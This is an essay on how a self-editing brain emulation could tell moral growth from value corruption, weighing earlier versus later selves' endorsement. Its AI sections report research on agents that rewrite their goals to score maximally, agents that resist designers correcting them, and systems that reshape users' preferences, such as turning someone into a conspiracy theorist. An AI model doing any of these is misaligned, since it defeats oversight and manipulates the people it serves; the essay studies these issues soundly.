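# Telling moral growth from value corruption in a mind that can edit itself

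## What can a self-editing mind change, and why is the change hard to judge?

A whole brain emulation, or upload, is a software model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human being, but philosophers and computer scientists have written about the possibility for decades, partly because an emulation could change itself in ways a person cannot. It could learn and reflect as a person does, but it could also edit the system that runs it. Some of those edits would affect its values, which are the things it cares about for their own sake, as distinct from its beliefs about how to get them. A doctor who finds out that a drug does not work has changed a belief, but if she stops caring whether her patients suffer, she has changed a value. She will then judge that change without caring about their suffering.

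*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that only has to match a brain's outputs, and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of biological detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

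Scientists are a long way from emulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had yet recorded the activity of every neuron in any organism's brain, and that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses (the junctions between neurons) measured about one cubic millimetre. In a survey of 312 neuroscientists reported in *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), the median estimate for a human emulation was about 2125, while the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) gives "likely a few decades". The "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford University announced in November 2026 is a different sort of project, in which the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build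 digital twin of human* (2026).

### What an emulation could alter

The simplest thing for such a mind to change is its speed. Sotala (2012) notes in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a mind on faster hardware would do more thinking in the same time, and that an advantage of only 10 per cent would add up to more than an extra month over a year. More hardware could also give an emulation something like a larger working memory, letting it follow several trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations before deciding. The emulation might also add new mental modules, including new senses, such as one for perceiving the structure of a computer program as directly as people perceive colour.

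Edits to feeling and motivation come closer to changing values. Sotala writes that an emulation could adjust its simulated neurons to mimic the effects of a drug or brain surgery, and could remove the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. People can already dull an emotion with a drug, but the drug has many other effects. An emulation that understood its own workings well enough might change the strength of one emotion, or delete a single desire, without changing anything else. That understanding would be hard to gain, and Sotala expects it to be harder for uploads than for an artificial mind that programmers had built to be easy to modify, especially if uploading arrives before neuroscientists fully understand the brain.

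Copying would make up for some of that ignorance. An emulation could create thousands or millions of copies of itself, try a different modification on each, test them over a long period and delete the ones that came out worse. If the copies are people, deleting them raises a moral problem. The emulation could also save a snapshot of itself and go back to it if an edit went wrong.

A backup is useful, however, only as long as somebody wants to restore it, and an edit to motivation can remove that desire. In Sotala's own example, an upload under stress because its friends are dying might give itself the delusion that they will always be alive. This would remove the stress, but it might also remove any wish to repair the damage.

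### Human values as a starting point

Much of the interest in emulations comes from people who worry about artificial intelligence. An AI might have any of an enormous range of goals, few of which would leave room for human beings, so building a powerful AI with acceptable goals looks very hard. An emulation seems to avoid this problem because it begins as a person. As Salamon put it in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, "They have our values." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do.) Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* also reports an informal poll at a workshop of the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI.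 The poll mainly shows how natural the idea seemed to an interested audience.

Human values do not guarantee that a mind will be safe. A commenter in the online discussion *A world of competing human emulations* points out that a perfect copy of a cruel or fanatical person would be cruel or fanatical, and could be as dangerous as a badly designed AI. Choosing carefully whom to upload might solve this problem, but the copy could still be unfaithful. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that most existing brain models leave out the slow processes by which synapses change with experience. It adds that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for those processes might come to resemble the original person after long exposure to a drug, recognisably similar but with altered learning, emotional regulation and personality. The person's values could then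 start to drift before she had edited anything.

Self-editing more directly threatens the argument that emulations are safe. That argument is about an emulation's starting state, but someone must make the emulation more capable before it is much use as a route to powerful AI. Small biochemical disturbances already alter personality, as the memo says, and making a person substantially smarter is a far larger intervention. Salamon grants in her own talk that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast." She adds that competition could also erode values if people can engineer job skills separately from the traits that normally come with them.

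Max Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he took up the subject hoping it would lead to AI that acts more in line with human values. He says he is now less certain of this because AI is developing so fast, so his change of mind is not evidence about self-editing either way.

### "Growing Up is Hard" and the replies to it

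The best-known argument that upgrades could shift a person's goals without her noticing comes from "Growing Up is Hard", a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. He argues that each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they normally function. Many generations of natural selection have made brains robust, but mainly to the conditions in which they evolved. Enlarging one region or strengthening one signal makes every part connected to it work under conditions that natural selection never tested. A first upgrade may still go well, but that is little evidence that the fifth or sixth will, because each later upgrade starts from a brain that is already further outside the range in which its parts work together.

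Yudkowsky supports this with two medical examples. Small imbalances in the brain's chemical messengers may be enough to cause full psychosis. Williams syndrome is a genetic condition that leaves the frontal lobes relatively large in an otherwise reduced brain. People with it are extremely sociable, and as children they lack the normal fear of strange adults. Following the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, he suggests that signals from the frontal lobes dominate because the signals that usually compete with them are weak. If that is correct, changing the relative size of brain regions can change whom a person trusts and what she pays attention to. But the explanation is disputed, and the syndrome affects a brain from the start of its growth, so it is at best an analogy for editing an adult brain.

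His worry about goals follows from the same view. What a person wants depends on a balance among her emotions, and an upgrade meant to change something else, such as intelligence, could gradually disturb that balance without any dramatic change to notice. Testing the upgrade on a copy first might not help, since some kinds of damage could take a long time to show.

One reply from readers of the essay was that everybody's goals shift over a lifetime without any editing, and people are mostly content with the result because they judge their new goals by those same goals, so an upgrade should be no different. Part of the answer is that ordinary life keeps most people within a fairly narrow range, while an edit could take someone far outside it. Contentment afterwards is also poor evidence that a change was good, since a person who deleted her own intelligence would not regret it either. Edited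 people will quite plausibly be satisfied with their new goals, but that doesn't settle whether they should be.

Others objected that Yudkowsky makes the brain sound too delicate. Biological systems tolerate a great deal of disturbance, patients often recover abilities after severe injuries, and a brain given small enhancements several years apart might have time to adjust to each one. But a brain can be robust to injury and ageing without being robust to changes that no brain has ever undergone. The 2026 memo distinguishes the basic machinery of thought from the processes behind learning and mood. The basic machinery seems to withstand damage well, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The processes behind learning and mood look more sensitive. Common antidepressants alter emotional processing, and a difference of one amino acid in a single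 enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. None of these effects amounts to corruption, and the memo is a rough analysis by a non-specialist source rather than a study. But if the pattern holds, an emulation that upgraded itself could pass every test of skill even though its character had changed.

Yudkowsky's argument also applies to some edits much more than to others. If an emulation speeds up every part of its brain equally, the parts still fit together. Even that may have side effects, because the brain learns by linking events that occur within certain intervals, and the outside world would not speed up with it. Still, an emulation that runs twice as fast has less reason to fear for its values than one that turns down a single emotion.

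### When the edit changes the judge

The term "value drift" covers all these cases. It means a change in values over time that nobody has shown to be an improvement, though it may be harmless or even good. Corruption is a change in values that makes the person worse, or that happens in a way that discredits the change. Moral growth is an improvement in values that the person can rightly regard as her own.

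Ana, an invented example, is a doctor who now lives as an emulation and still treats patients. She might reduce her distress at suffering and, as a result, care less about it. Or she might come to care about animals, whose suffering she had always ignored. Either change could happen through reflection or through an edit, which makes four cases.

| | By reflection | By edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana comes to care less about suffering** | Over several years she concludes that her distress does her patients no good. She trains herself to stay calm, and in time finds that their suffering matters less to her. | One evening she lowers the strength of her distress. Within a week her patients' suffering matters less to her. |
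| **Ana comes to care about animals** | She reads about pain in animals, finds no good reason to ignore it, and gradually begins to care. | She strengthens her emotional response to animals in pain, and from the next morning she cares. |

We can't yet say that caring less is corruption or that caring about animals is growth, though that is how they look. Ana may make better decisions at the bedside if she is calmer, and she may neglect the people on her ward if she cannot stop thinking about slaughterhouses.

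She could check many other edits independently. She could time herself against a clock after speeding up, or test an improved memory on a list of words. The central difficulty with changing a value is that she has to judge whether the new one is better by what she cares about, which the edit has just changed.

The difficulty can be stated in terms of evidence. Suppose that Ana approves of the edit afterwards. How far should that raise her confidence that she has grown? By the ordinary rule for updating on evidence,

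odds of growth over corruption after approval = odds before × P(approval if growth) ÷ P(approval if corruption).

If she has grown, she will probably approve of the change. She will probably also approve if she has carelessly dulled her concern for suffering, because that concern is what would have made her object. Since approval is likely either way, it barely changes the odds that she has grown rather than been corrupted. Regret would be informative, but the more thorough the corruption, the less likely she is to feel any. Philosophers make the same point with an imaginary pill that gives a peaceful man a wish to murder, which in turn gives him a reason to be glad he took it.

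Copies and backups do not remove the problem. Ana could keep a copy of herself from before the edit and ask for its opinion, but the copy would judge by her old values. If she had never cared about animals, the copy might well object to her starting to. She could also test the edit on copies, but somebody would still have to decide which copy turned out better. Sotala mentions another precaution, a formal proof that an edit leaves a mind's present goals intact. But a mind that accepted only edits with such a proof would freeze its values and prevent any further moral growth.

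How bad this is depends on how much of Ana the edit changes. If she changes only the strength of her distress, she keeps her sense of duty and her respect for her colleagues' opinion, and these may help her notice that she has begun to cut corners. Ordinary moral change usually leaves a person with some values intact, which she can use to judge the change. An edit to all of Ana's values at once would leave her without any, and Yudkowsky's argument gives some reason to think that even a narrow edit may change more than she intended.

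### Three questions about a changed value

People who ask whether a change like Ana's was good may be asking whether the new value is better than the old one, whether the change came about properly, or whether the new value is still her own. These questions can have different answers. Ana could reason carefully and honestly for years and end up indifferent to suffering, which may be a very bad result even if nothing was wrong with the process. Or the hospital that runs her could install a concern for animals overnight without asking her. That might be a better value than the one she had, but she did not come by it properly and could reasonably deny that it was hers.

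Philosophers have long disagreed about whether one value can be better than another regardless of what anyone thinks. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants. Anti-realists deny this. Some of them think there are no moral truths, and others think moral truths depend on people's attitudes. For a realist, if animal suffering matters, then Ana was missing something before she cared about it, and an edit that made her care brought her closer to the truth. She would still need a way to find out whether it matters, because the edit would have made her feel that she had discovered a truth even if she hadn't. An anti-realist who ties "better" to attitudes has to say whose attitudes count. If they are Ana's, it matters a great deal whether they are her attitudes from before the edit or after it.

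Whether a person survives an edit is a separate question from whether her new values are her own, though the two are easy to confuse. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, asks whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. He is fairly optimistic about consciousness. If tiny devices replaced a brain's neurons one at a time, each doing exactly the job of the neuron it replaced, the person's behaviour would never change, and he finds it implausible that her consciousness would vanish at one particular neuron or fade while she went on insisting that all was well. He is unsure enough about identity that he would hesitate before an upload that destroyed his brain. But suppose the emulated Ana is conscious and really is Ana. She then remains the same person when she edits herself, as a man does when he is brainwashed, but the values she ends up with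 may be no more her own than the brainwashed man's are his.

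## Should the earlier self, the later self or both judge the change?

Even if the edited Ana is the same person who sat down one evening to lower her distress, she can disagree with herself about the edit. Beforehand she may dread becoming a doctor who cares less, and a week later she may be glad she went ahead. Prior endorsement is approval by the self before a change, and later endorsement is approval by the self after it. Either might settle whether Ana has grown. A third option, two-ended endorsement, requires both selves to approve. A fourth is to treat the two selves as parties with competing interests and look for a compromise.

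### The earlier self

The earlier self has an obvious claim to judge, since the edit has not yet changed its values. Parfit (1984) gives the best-known example of someone who acts on that claim in *Reasons and Persons*. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self", but in middle age he does ask for her consent.

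Most people think that a person in his right mind can release someone from a promise made to him. A smoker who begs for the cigarettes that a friend has promised to withhold is an exception, because addiction clouds his judgement, but Parfit stipulates that nothing clouds the Russian's. He compares the ordinary view of promises to the case of a general who tells his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, then tells them to retreat. The troops should retreat, and by the same reasoning the wife should give in. Parfit thinks she can still reasonably feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man she loved, and in a sense he no longer exists. On Parfit's view, psychological connections such as memories, intentions and character traits are what matter in a person's survival. When these become weak enough, it is natural to speak of a new self.

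This explains how an earlier self could keep a claim on other people's loyalty, but it gives no reason to think that his ideals are better. A different young landowner might believe that peasants are fit only to serve, sign a document that keeps them on his land for ever, and make his wife promise never to let him revoke it. If he became ashamed of the document in middle age, his wife might feel the same loyalty to the man she married, yet few people would call her husband corrupted. Parfit mentions the pleasure-seeking Italian youth who became St Francis as a case of great psychological discontinuity. If that youth had been able to bind his later self to a life of pleasure, he would have prevented a change that most people admire.

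An emulation could bind itself much more tightly than the Russian, who had to rely on a legal document and his wife. Ana could give a saved copy of herself sole control over her settings, and run the copy only when she wanted to change them, so that it would never mellow. But the copy would block good edits along with bad ones.

An earlier self may also care too little about what happens to the later one. Parfit describes a boy who starts smoking although he knows it may make him suffer fifty years later. The boy hardly cares, because he does not identify with the old man he will become. Parfit compares such future selves to future generations, who cannot defend themselves and have no vote. An emulation that gave up its capacity for pleasure to work longer hours might be treating its later self as the boy treats his.

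Even a considerate earlier self may not know what she is approving. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a child, and she also imagines becoming a vampire. Someone who has not had such an experience cannot tell what it will be like or how much she will value it, so she cannot compare it with her present life in the usual way. Paul suggests that such a person might still choose the experience to find out who she will become. If a deep edit is transformative in this sense, Ana can endorse it beforehand only without knowing what it will be like.

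Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that pregnancy and parenthood are impossible to imagine beforehand. She adds that even if they were, a woman could decide rationally by relying on what others tell her about the value of these experiences. An emulation would have an unusually good witness in an edited copy of itself. Ana could learn from the copy whether it still stays late with frightened patients, and judge the answer by her own values. The copy's opinion of the edit may be less reliable, because the copy may be glad to exist. Harman considers a similar objection, that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad that their children exist and may not realise how little this shows about whether they chose well.

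### The later self

The later self at least knows what the change is like. The standard objection to letting that self decide is the murder pill mentioned earlier, which comes from *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI and related philosophy. The pill would make a man think murder is right, but he should not conclude beforehand that murder will therefore be all right and the pill is a good one. The article compares this to a pill that changes how many apples he believes are on a table, which would not change the number of apples.

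On the theory the article defends, what is right for a person depends on what his present way of deciding would lead to if he knew more, considered more arguments and understood himself better. On this theory, the pill changes what he wants but not what is right.

That verdict on the pill seems correct, but the theory reaches it by starting from the self who has not yet taken the pill. Readers accept that starting point because they share his view of murder. A bigot could object to his reform in the same terms, saying that it would merely make him want something other than what is right. Defenders of the theory can answer that the bigot would have given up his prejudice if he had known more and thought longer, whereas no amount of knowledge would have persuaded the peaceful man to murder. That may well be true, but this answer makes an idealized self the judge, instead of either of the man's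 actual selves.

Later approval is weak evidence of growth, because corrupted selves tend to approve as well. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 per cent of selves who have grown approve of their change and 98 per cent of corrupted selves approve of theirs. Approval then favours growth by 0.99 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.01 to 1, so someone who had thought growth and corruption equally likely would move from 50 per cent confidence in growth to about 50.3 per cent. If the remaining 1 per cent of grown selves and 2 per cent of corrupted selves feel regret, then regret favours corruption by 2 to 1 and would lower that person's confidence in growth from 50 per cent to about 33 per cent.

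Among 1,000 selves that had grown morally and 1,000 that had been corrupted, only 30 would feel any regret. Asking Ana again every morning would not help, because repeated approvals from the same altered mind are not independent opinions.

Ana's verdict would be better evidence if the edit were narrower. If she kept her sense of duty, perhaps only 60 per cent of the corrupted versions of her would approve. Approval would then favour growth by 1.65 to 1, and regret would favour corruption by 40 to 1. But growth might also make people harder on themselves. If only 90 per cent of grown selves approved, against 98 per cent of corrupted ones, approval would be slight evidence of corruption. The value of Ana's approval as evidence therefore depends on how often grown and corrupted selves approve. Nobody knows these rates for emulations, although experiments on how readily people endorse altered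 attitudes give some idea of the rates in humans.

All this assumes that the edit may have damaged the later self's judgement. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that later approval can mislead even when that judgement is sound. She begins with an evening when she was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should. This reasoning is sensible, but it is clearly bad if the gladness will come from a drug that warps her perceptions. Harman therefore sets such cases aside and considers only gladness that is reasonable and rests on no misleading evidence.

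Even then the reasoning can fail. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child knows that she would love the child and be glad to have had it. Harman thinks she should wait until she is better prepared to be a mother. Yet if the girl goes ahead, her later gladness will be entirely reasonable, because she will love the actual child. She can be glad she had the child while admitting that her own life would have gone much better if she had waited.

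The girl's reasoning seems to depend on the general principle that if someone expects to have a reasonable preference later, and to be no worse placed to judge then, she should have it now. A principle like this is plausible for beliefs, which always aim at the truth, so a person can treat her better-informed future self as an expert. Harman argues that preferences have no such single aim. Which preferences are reasonable depends partly on whom a person loves and what sort of person she has become. Both of these change, so the mother has a reason that the girl does not yet have.

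A simpler diagnosis is that the girl will be glad whatever she does. If she waits, she will love the child she has in her twenties and be glad that she waited. Harman accepts that this shows something has gone wrong, since the same reasoning would support both having a child now and waiting. But she doesn't think it is the whole explanation. People often suppose that two choices are both reasonable if they will be happy with either, but being glad either way would not make it reasonable for the girl to have a baby at fourteen.

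Harman's army example comes closest to self-editing. Someone considers joining the reserves in peacetime. She does not mind her laziness and rather likes her tendency to challenge authority. Service would make her tougher and more obedient, and she would come to value these traits. Harman admits that "I'll be glad I did it" may look like a good argument here, but thinks it has the same fault as the girl's. Suppose Ana lowers her distress. A year later she may enjoy being calm and have friends who have only known her calm. These are good reasons for her to be glad of the edit afterwards, but they are not yet reasons to make it while she is still anxious.

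Harman's argument therefore allows us to accept that an edited person is reasonable to be content with who she is, even if we think she should not have made the edit.

Harman leaves one variant of the reasoning open. Suppose a person would be glad if she acted and would regret it if she did not, and neither attitude would rest on a mistake. None of Harman's cases refutes the claim that she should then act, though they give Harman some reason to doubt it. For Ana, this means asking how she would feel if she did not edit herself. If she would be content then too, her predicted gladness after the edit gives her little guidance. If she would regret having done nothing, that regret is more informative, because it would belong to a self that no edit had altered.

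### Approval from both selves

Two-ended endorsement seems to combine the strengths of the earlier and later selves as judges. The young Russian could veto the loss of his ideals, and nobody could defend the murder pill by pointing out that the murderer it creates is content. But it still rejects some moral growth and accepts some corruption.

A bigot moves to a new town, gets to know the people he despised and slowly stops despising them. He is glad of the change, but his earlier self would have refused it because of the prejudice he has since lost. The change therefore fails a test that requires the earlier self's approval. The worse a person's values are to begin with, the more growth she is likely to refuse. Both selves can also approve of a change for the worse. An ambitious emulation might delete its conscience because it keeps getting in the way of its career, and never miss it. Its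 earlier self approved because it already cared more about success than about decency.

In practice, two-ended endorsement, which requires both selves to approve, also depends almost entirely on the earlier self, because the later self rarely rejects the change. Suppose that earlier selves would approve of 60 per cent of the changes that are growth and 20 per cent of those that are corruption. Their approval then favours growth by 3 to 1. If later selves approve of 99 per cent of growth and 98 per cent of corruption, regardless of what the earlier selves thought, requiring their approval as well raises the ratio only to about 3.03 to 1. The earlier selves will already have rejected two fifths of the changes that are growth.

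The test is better at showing whether a change was wanted than whether it was an improvement. If the hospital installed a concern for animals in Ana without asking her, she would have a complaint even if she came to be glad of it. She would be protected by a rule that nobody may edit another person's values without approval from both the earlier and the later self. For that purpose, it would not matter much that such approval is a poor guide to growth.

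Requiring approval from both selves can also expose unintended changes, as long as both approve of the same thing. Ana might consent to "less distress" and find out a week later that she also cares less about her patients, which she never consented to. If she had written down beforehand what she expected to change and what she expected to keep, her later self could check the list, and might admit that a concern had gone even if she no longer missed it. The approval is worth more when it covers the whole result, including side effects.

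### Giving each self a weight

If neither self has the right to decide alone, they might share the decision. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person facing a choice that may change her values should take a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves value the outcomes. Suppose Ana's earlier and later selves each score two options out of ten.

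| | Leave herself as she is | Make the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | 10 | 4 |
| Later self | 2 | 9 |
| Average with equal weights | 6 | 6.5 |
| Average with 0.6 for the earlier self and 0.4 for the later | 6.8 | 6 |

Ana should make the edit if both selves get equal weight, but not if her earlier self's weight exceeds about 0.54. The method makes the disagreement precise and lets a strong preference count for more than a mild one. But it is hard to see what would justify giving the earlier self a weight of 0.6 rather than 0.5, and that choice changes the answer.

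Another question is why Ana should give any weight now to preferences she does not yet have. Some philosophers who trace all of a person's reasons to her desires hold that only her current desires are a fundamental source of reasons. Parfit objected that such theories cannot explain why future reasons have authority in the present. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks that Parfit was partly right and that future reasons sometimes do have this authority. That may be as much as a defender of weighting can hope for, since nobody would want the man with the murder pill to give any weight to his future wish to kill.

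Parfit's work suggests one way to set the weights. He argues that a person can rationally care less about her future self the less psychologically connected she will be to that self. Ana might then give less weight to a later self whom an edit had changed greatly. That self's satisfaction would do less to justify a drastic edit, but her misery if the edit went badly would also count for less, which is the wrong result for someone deciding whether to take a risk. Parfit thought that great imprudence was morally wrong even when it was not irrational, because people should not do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others.

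Another objection is that an edit can change the scale the later self uses to score the options. Suppose the edit halves the strength of all Ana's feelings, so that her later self scores the options at 1 and 4.5. She still prefers having made the edit, and in the same proportion, but with equal weights the averages are now 5.5 for staying as she is and 4.25 for the edit, so the result reverses. If the edit instead made Ana feel everything ten times as strongly, her later scores would be 20 and 90, and the edit would win easily even if her later self had only 0.4 of the weight. If stronger feelings count for more, the surest way to justify an edit is to make the later self feel very strongly in favor of it.

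Pettigrew recognises that comparing scores between selves is a problem. One remedy is to find two outcomes whose difference matters equally to both selves, such as an hour of severe pain and an hour without it, and to rescale the scores so that this difference is the same size for each self. This may work well enough for a person whose tastes shift with age. But an emulation could edit how much pain matters to it, along with anything else that might be used to match the scales.

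The table also counts only the later self who will exist if Ana makes the edit, and who scores "leave herself as she is" at 2. If Ana doesn't make the edit, her later self may be content and score the same option at 10. If each option is instead judged by the later self it would produce, staying averages 10 and the edit averages 6.5. This seems fairer to the life Ana would actually lead, but it favours whichever option would leave her most pleased with herself, and Harman's cases show that being pleased can be weak evidence that she chose well.

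### Agents that can foresee their own edits

Researchers in artificial intelligence have met the same choice of judge in a mathematical form. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study an idealised agent whose goals take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives each possible course of events a score between 0 and 1. At every step the agent can act on the world and also replace its utility function. Write h₁, h₂ and so on for everything that has happened up to each step, and u₁, u₂ and so on for the utility function that the agent has at each step. Looking ahead from the first step, the agent could add up its expected scores in either of two ways:

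judging by future goals: u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

judging by present goals: u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later scores less weight. The lines differ only in whose utility function assigns the scores.

An agent that judges by future goals can easily get the highest possible total by adopting a utility function that gives every course of events a score of 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that total is 10. Everitt and colleagues call this agent hedonistic. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug allowing it to rewrite its own goal. It changes the goal so that every move gets the top score, and then has no reason to play well.

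An agent that judges by its present goals, and correctly foresees how its edits would change its behaviour, does the opposite. If the chess program foresaw that a satisfied version of itself would play badly, it would leave its goal alone, because it now wants to win. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion earlier for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent with this foresight will make only edits that are harmless by its original goals, even if it breaks ties at random. They also describe an agent that judges by present goals but ignores how an edit would change its later behaviour. Without that foresight, it is indifferent between editing and not editing, and may damage itself by accident. Ana would resemble this agent if she lowered her distress for comfort and forgot that she would also treat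 her patients differently.

The two ways of scoring correspond roughly to later and prior endorsement, and the proofs add to the case against each. The earlier calculation with 99 and 98 per cent treated Ana's approval as weak evidence about an edit she had made for some other reason. If she instead searches through thousands of possible edits for the one that will leave her most satisfied, she is likely to find one that makes her easy to satisfy, and her approval will then be almost worthless as evidence. Judging by present goals avoids this, but Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a mistake in its goal. If its goals were supposed to improve as it learned, it would want to stop learning.

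People are not quite like either agent. They have no fixed utility function, and many want to do what is right even when it differs from what they now think is right. Someone who wants this can approve of having her mind changed before it happens. The theorem about present goals allows this, but only if the wish to be corrected is among her values before the edit.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider an AI system that serves a person and can also change what that person wants. Each state of mind has its own reward function, which scores what the system does. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and the system can turn him into someone who loves them. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. A system that adds up these scores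 will have a net gain of 100 by the third exposure, so it will convert him.

Counting only the original preferences creates different problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and will pull him back if he starts to have doubts. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The system will encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however unhappy he is.

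Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences the system should serve.

| Rule | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Approval at the end excuses any influence |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | She may be stuck with them, or miserable later |
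| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | The system cannot help her do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, if the system leaves their natural course unchanged | The system may be able to do very little |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Some harmful influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers think correct | Somebody has to choose it |
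| Unambiguous desirability | Every set she could come to have | Often only doing nothing passes |

The last rule is the closest to two-ended endorsement, but it is much stricter. A plan passes only if every self that the person could become would expect to do at least as well under it as under inaction, judged by that self's own values. Formally, EU_θ(plan) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable state of mind θ, where EU is expected utility. Among the plans that pass, the system must choose one that it could not improve for any self without making another self worse off. This rule ensures that no self can complain that the system's existence has harmed it. But in Bob's case only inaction passes, and Ana's edit would also fail, because her earlier self scores the edit at 4 and staying as she is at 10.

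For an emulation, a rule that gives every possible later self a veto over any plan would be close to a ban on change. A mind that can edit itself freely could turn into a wider range of people than an ordinary person could, including a sadist, a fanatic, or someone who wants every later version of itself to suffer, and each of them would have a veto. Excluding the corrupt selves would help, but the rule provides no way to identify them.

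Other rules have this gap too. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence in Bob's example may look desirable if we change only the story and keep all the numbers the same. Suppose Bob starts out indifferent to animals and the system shows him what their lives are like. His earlier self could object just as strongly as before and his later self could approve just as warmly, yet most readers would reverse their verdict. The scores measure how much each self likes the outcome, but not whether it has good reason to.

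They also leave out how the change came about. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people in their model can't directly express preferences about changes in their own preferences. Ana might be willing to grow calmer through years of practice but not overnight by an edit. In the model she could say so only indirectly, by giving different scores to the system's actions.

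## Can small endorsed steps or an idealized self settle the matter?

Somebody who would refuse to become a different doctor overnight may still agree to change slightly, and later to change slightly again. If Ana lowers her distress a little, the doctor she is the next morning will share nearly all her values, so that doctor's approval of another small reduction should count nearly as much as Ana's own. This offers a way around the disagreement between the earlier and the later self, since each self has to approve only the next small edit. Another way is to ask what an idealized Ana would say, one who knows more, has reflected longer and reasons better.

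### Chains of approved edits

Approval does not carry over from one end of a chain to the other. Imagine that Ana answers a hundred questions about what matters to her, such as whether to stay late with a frightened patient. She decides that she is willing to become anyone who would still give at least 70 of the same answers, and each later self holds its own successor to the same standard. Now assume that every edit changes 5 per cent of the answers, spread evenly over the list, and that no answer ever changes back. Then

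share of the first self's answers left after n edits = 0.95ⁿ

After six edits, 73.5 per cent of the first Ana's answers remain. After the seventh, only 69.8 per cent remain, so that edit produces someone the first Ana would not have agreed to become. After twenty, about 36 per cent remain. Yet each self agreed with its successor on 95 per cent of answers, far more than it required.

Smaller edits only delay the problem. If each one changes 1 per cent of the answers, Ana crosses her line at the 36th edit, and after a hundred edits about 37 per cent of her original answers remain. An emulation that edited itself every evening would make a hundred edits in little more than three months.

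These figures assume that later edits never undo earlier changes. If all the questions have yes-or-no answers, a later edit will sometimes flip an answer back, so agreement will fall more slowly. It drops below 70 per cent at the ninth edit and is about 56 per cent after twenty, though two people who answered by tossing coins would agree on about half. A protected core slows the fall more. If no edit touches 60 of the hundred answers, Ana's agreement takes 28 edits to drop below 70 per cent and can never drop below 60. Real edits would also affect some answers more than others. Lowering her distress would mostly change her answers about patients, which may be the ones she cares about most.

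Small steps can add up to moral growth in the same way. Before moving to a new town, the bigot would have refused to lose his prejudice. But he might have agreed to eat lunch with one neighbour, and after that lunch he might have agreed to help the neighbour move house. A chain of endorsed steps can therefore allow growth that two-ended endorsement blocks, but it allows Ana's slide just as easily. Each calmer Ana finds that her remaining distress still keeps her awake and helps nobody, so she turns it down a little further, approving each step as sincerely as the bigot approved his.

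After each edit, Ana could compare her answers with those of her first self as well as her latest self. If she used the comparison to veto edits, it would stop both her and the bigot at a certain distance from where they began, whether they were improving or getting worse. It works better as a warning. When agreement falls to 70 per cent, she stops editing and reviews the thirty changed answers one at a time, perhaps with a saved copy of the first Ana defending the original answers. She may find that she can explain most of the changes, but that four or five happened without her noticing.

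Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who edited a *Special Issue on Mind Uploading* with Matthew Iklé in 2012, proposes a different condition, that growth should stay comprehensible to the mind that is growing. This would rule out a leap from Ana to a mind whose reasons she could not follow. It suits someone who wants to grow, but not without limit. But Ana can understand how she would come to care less, and a series of steps that are each easy to follow may still end somewhere the first Ana would find baffling. Requiring comprehension as well as approval does add an explanation for each step, which someone other than Ana could check.

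### The case for starting small

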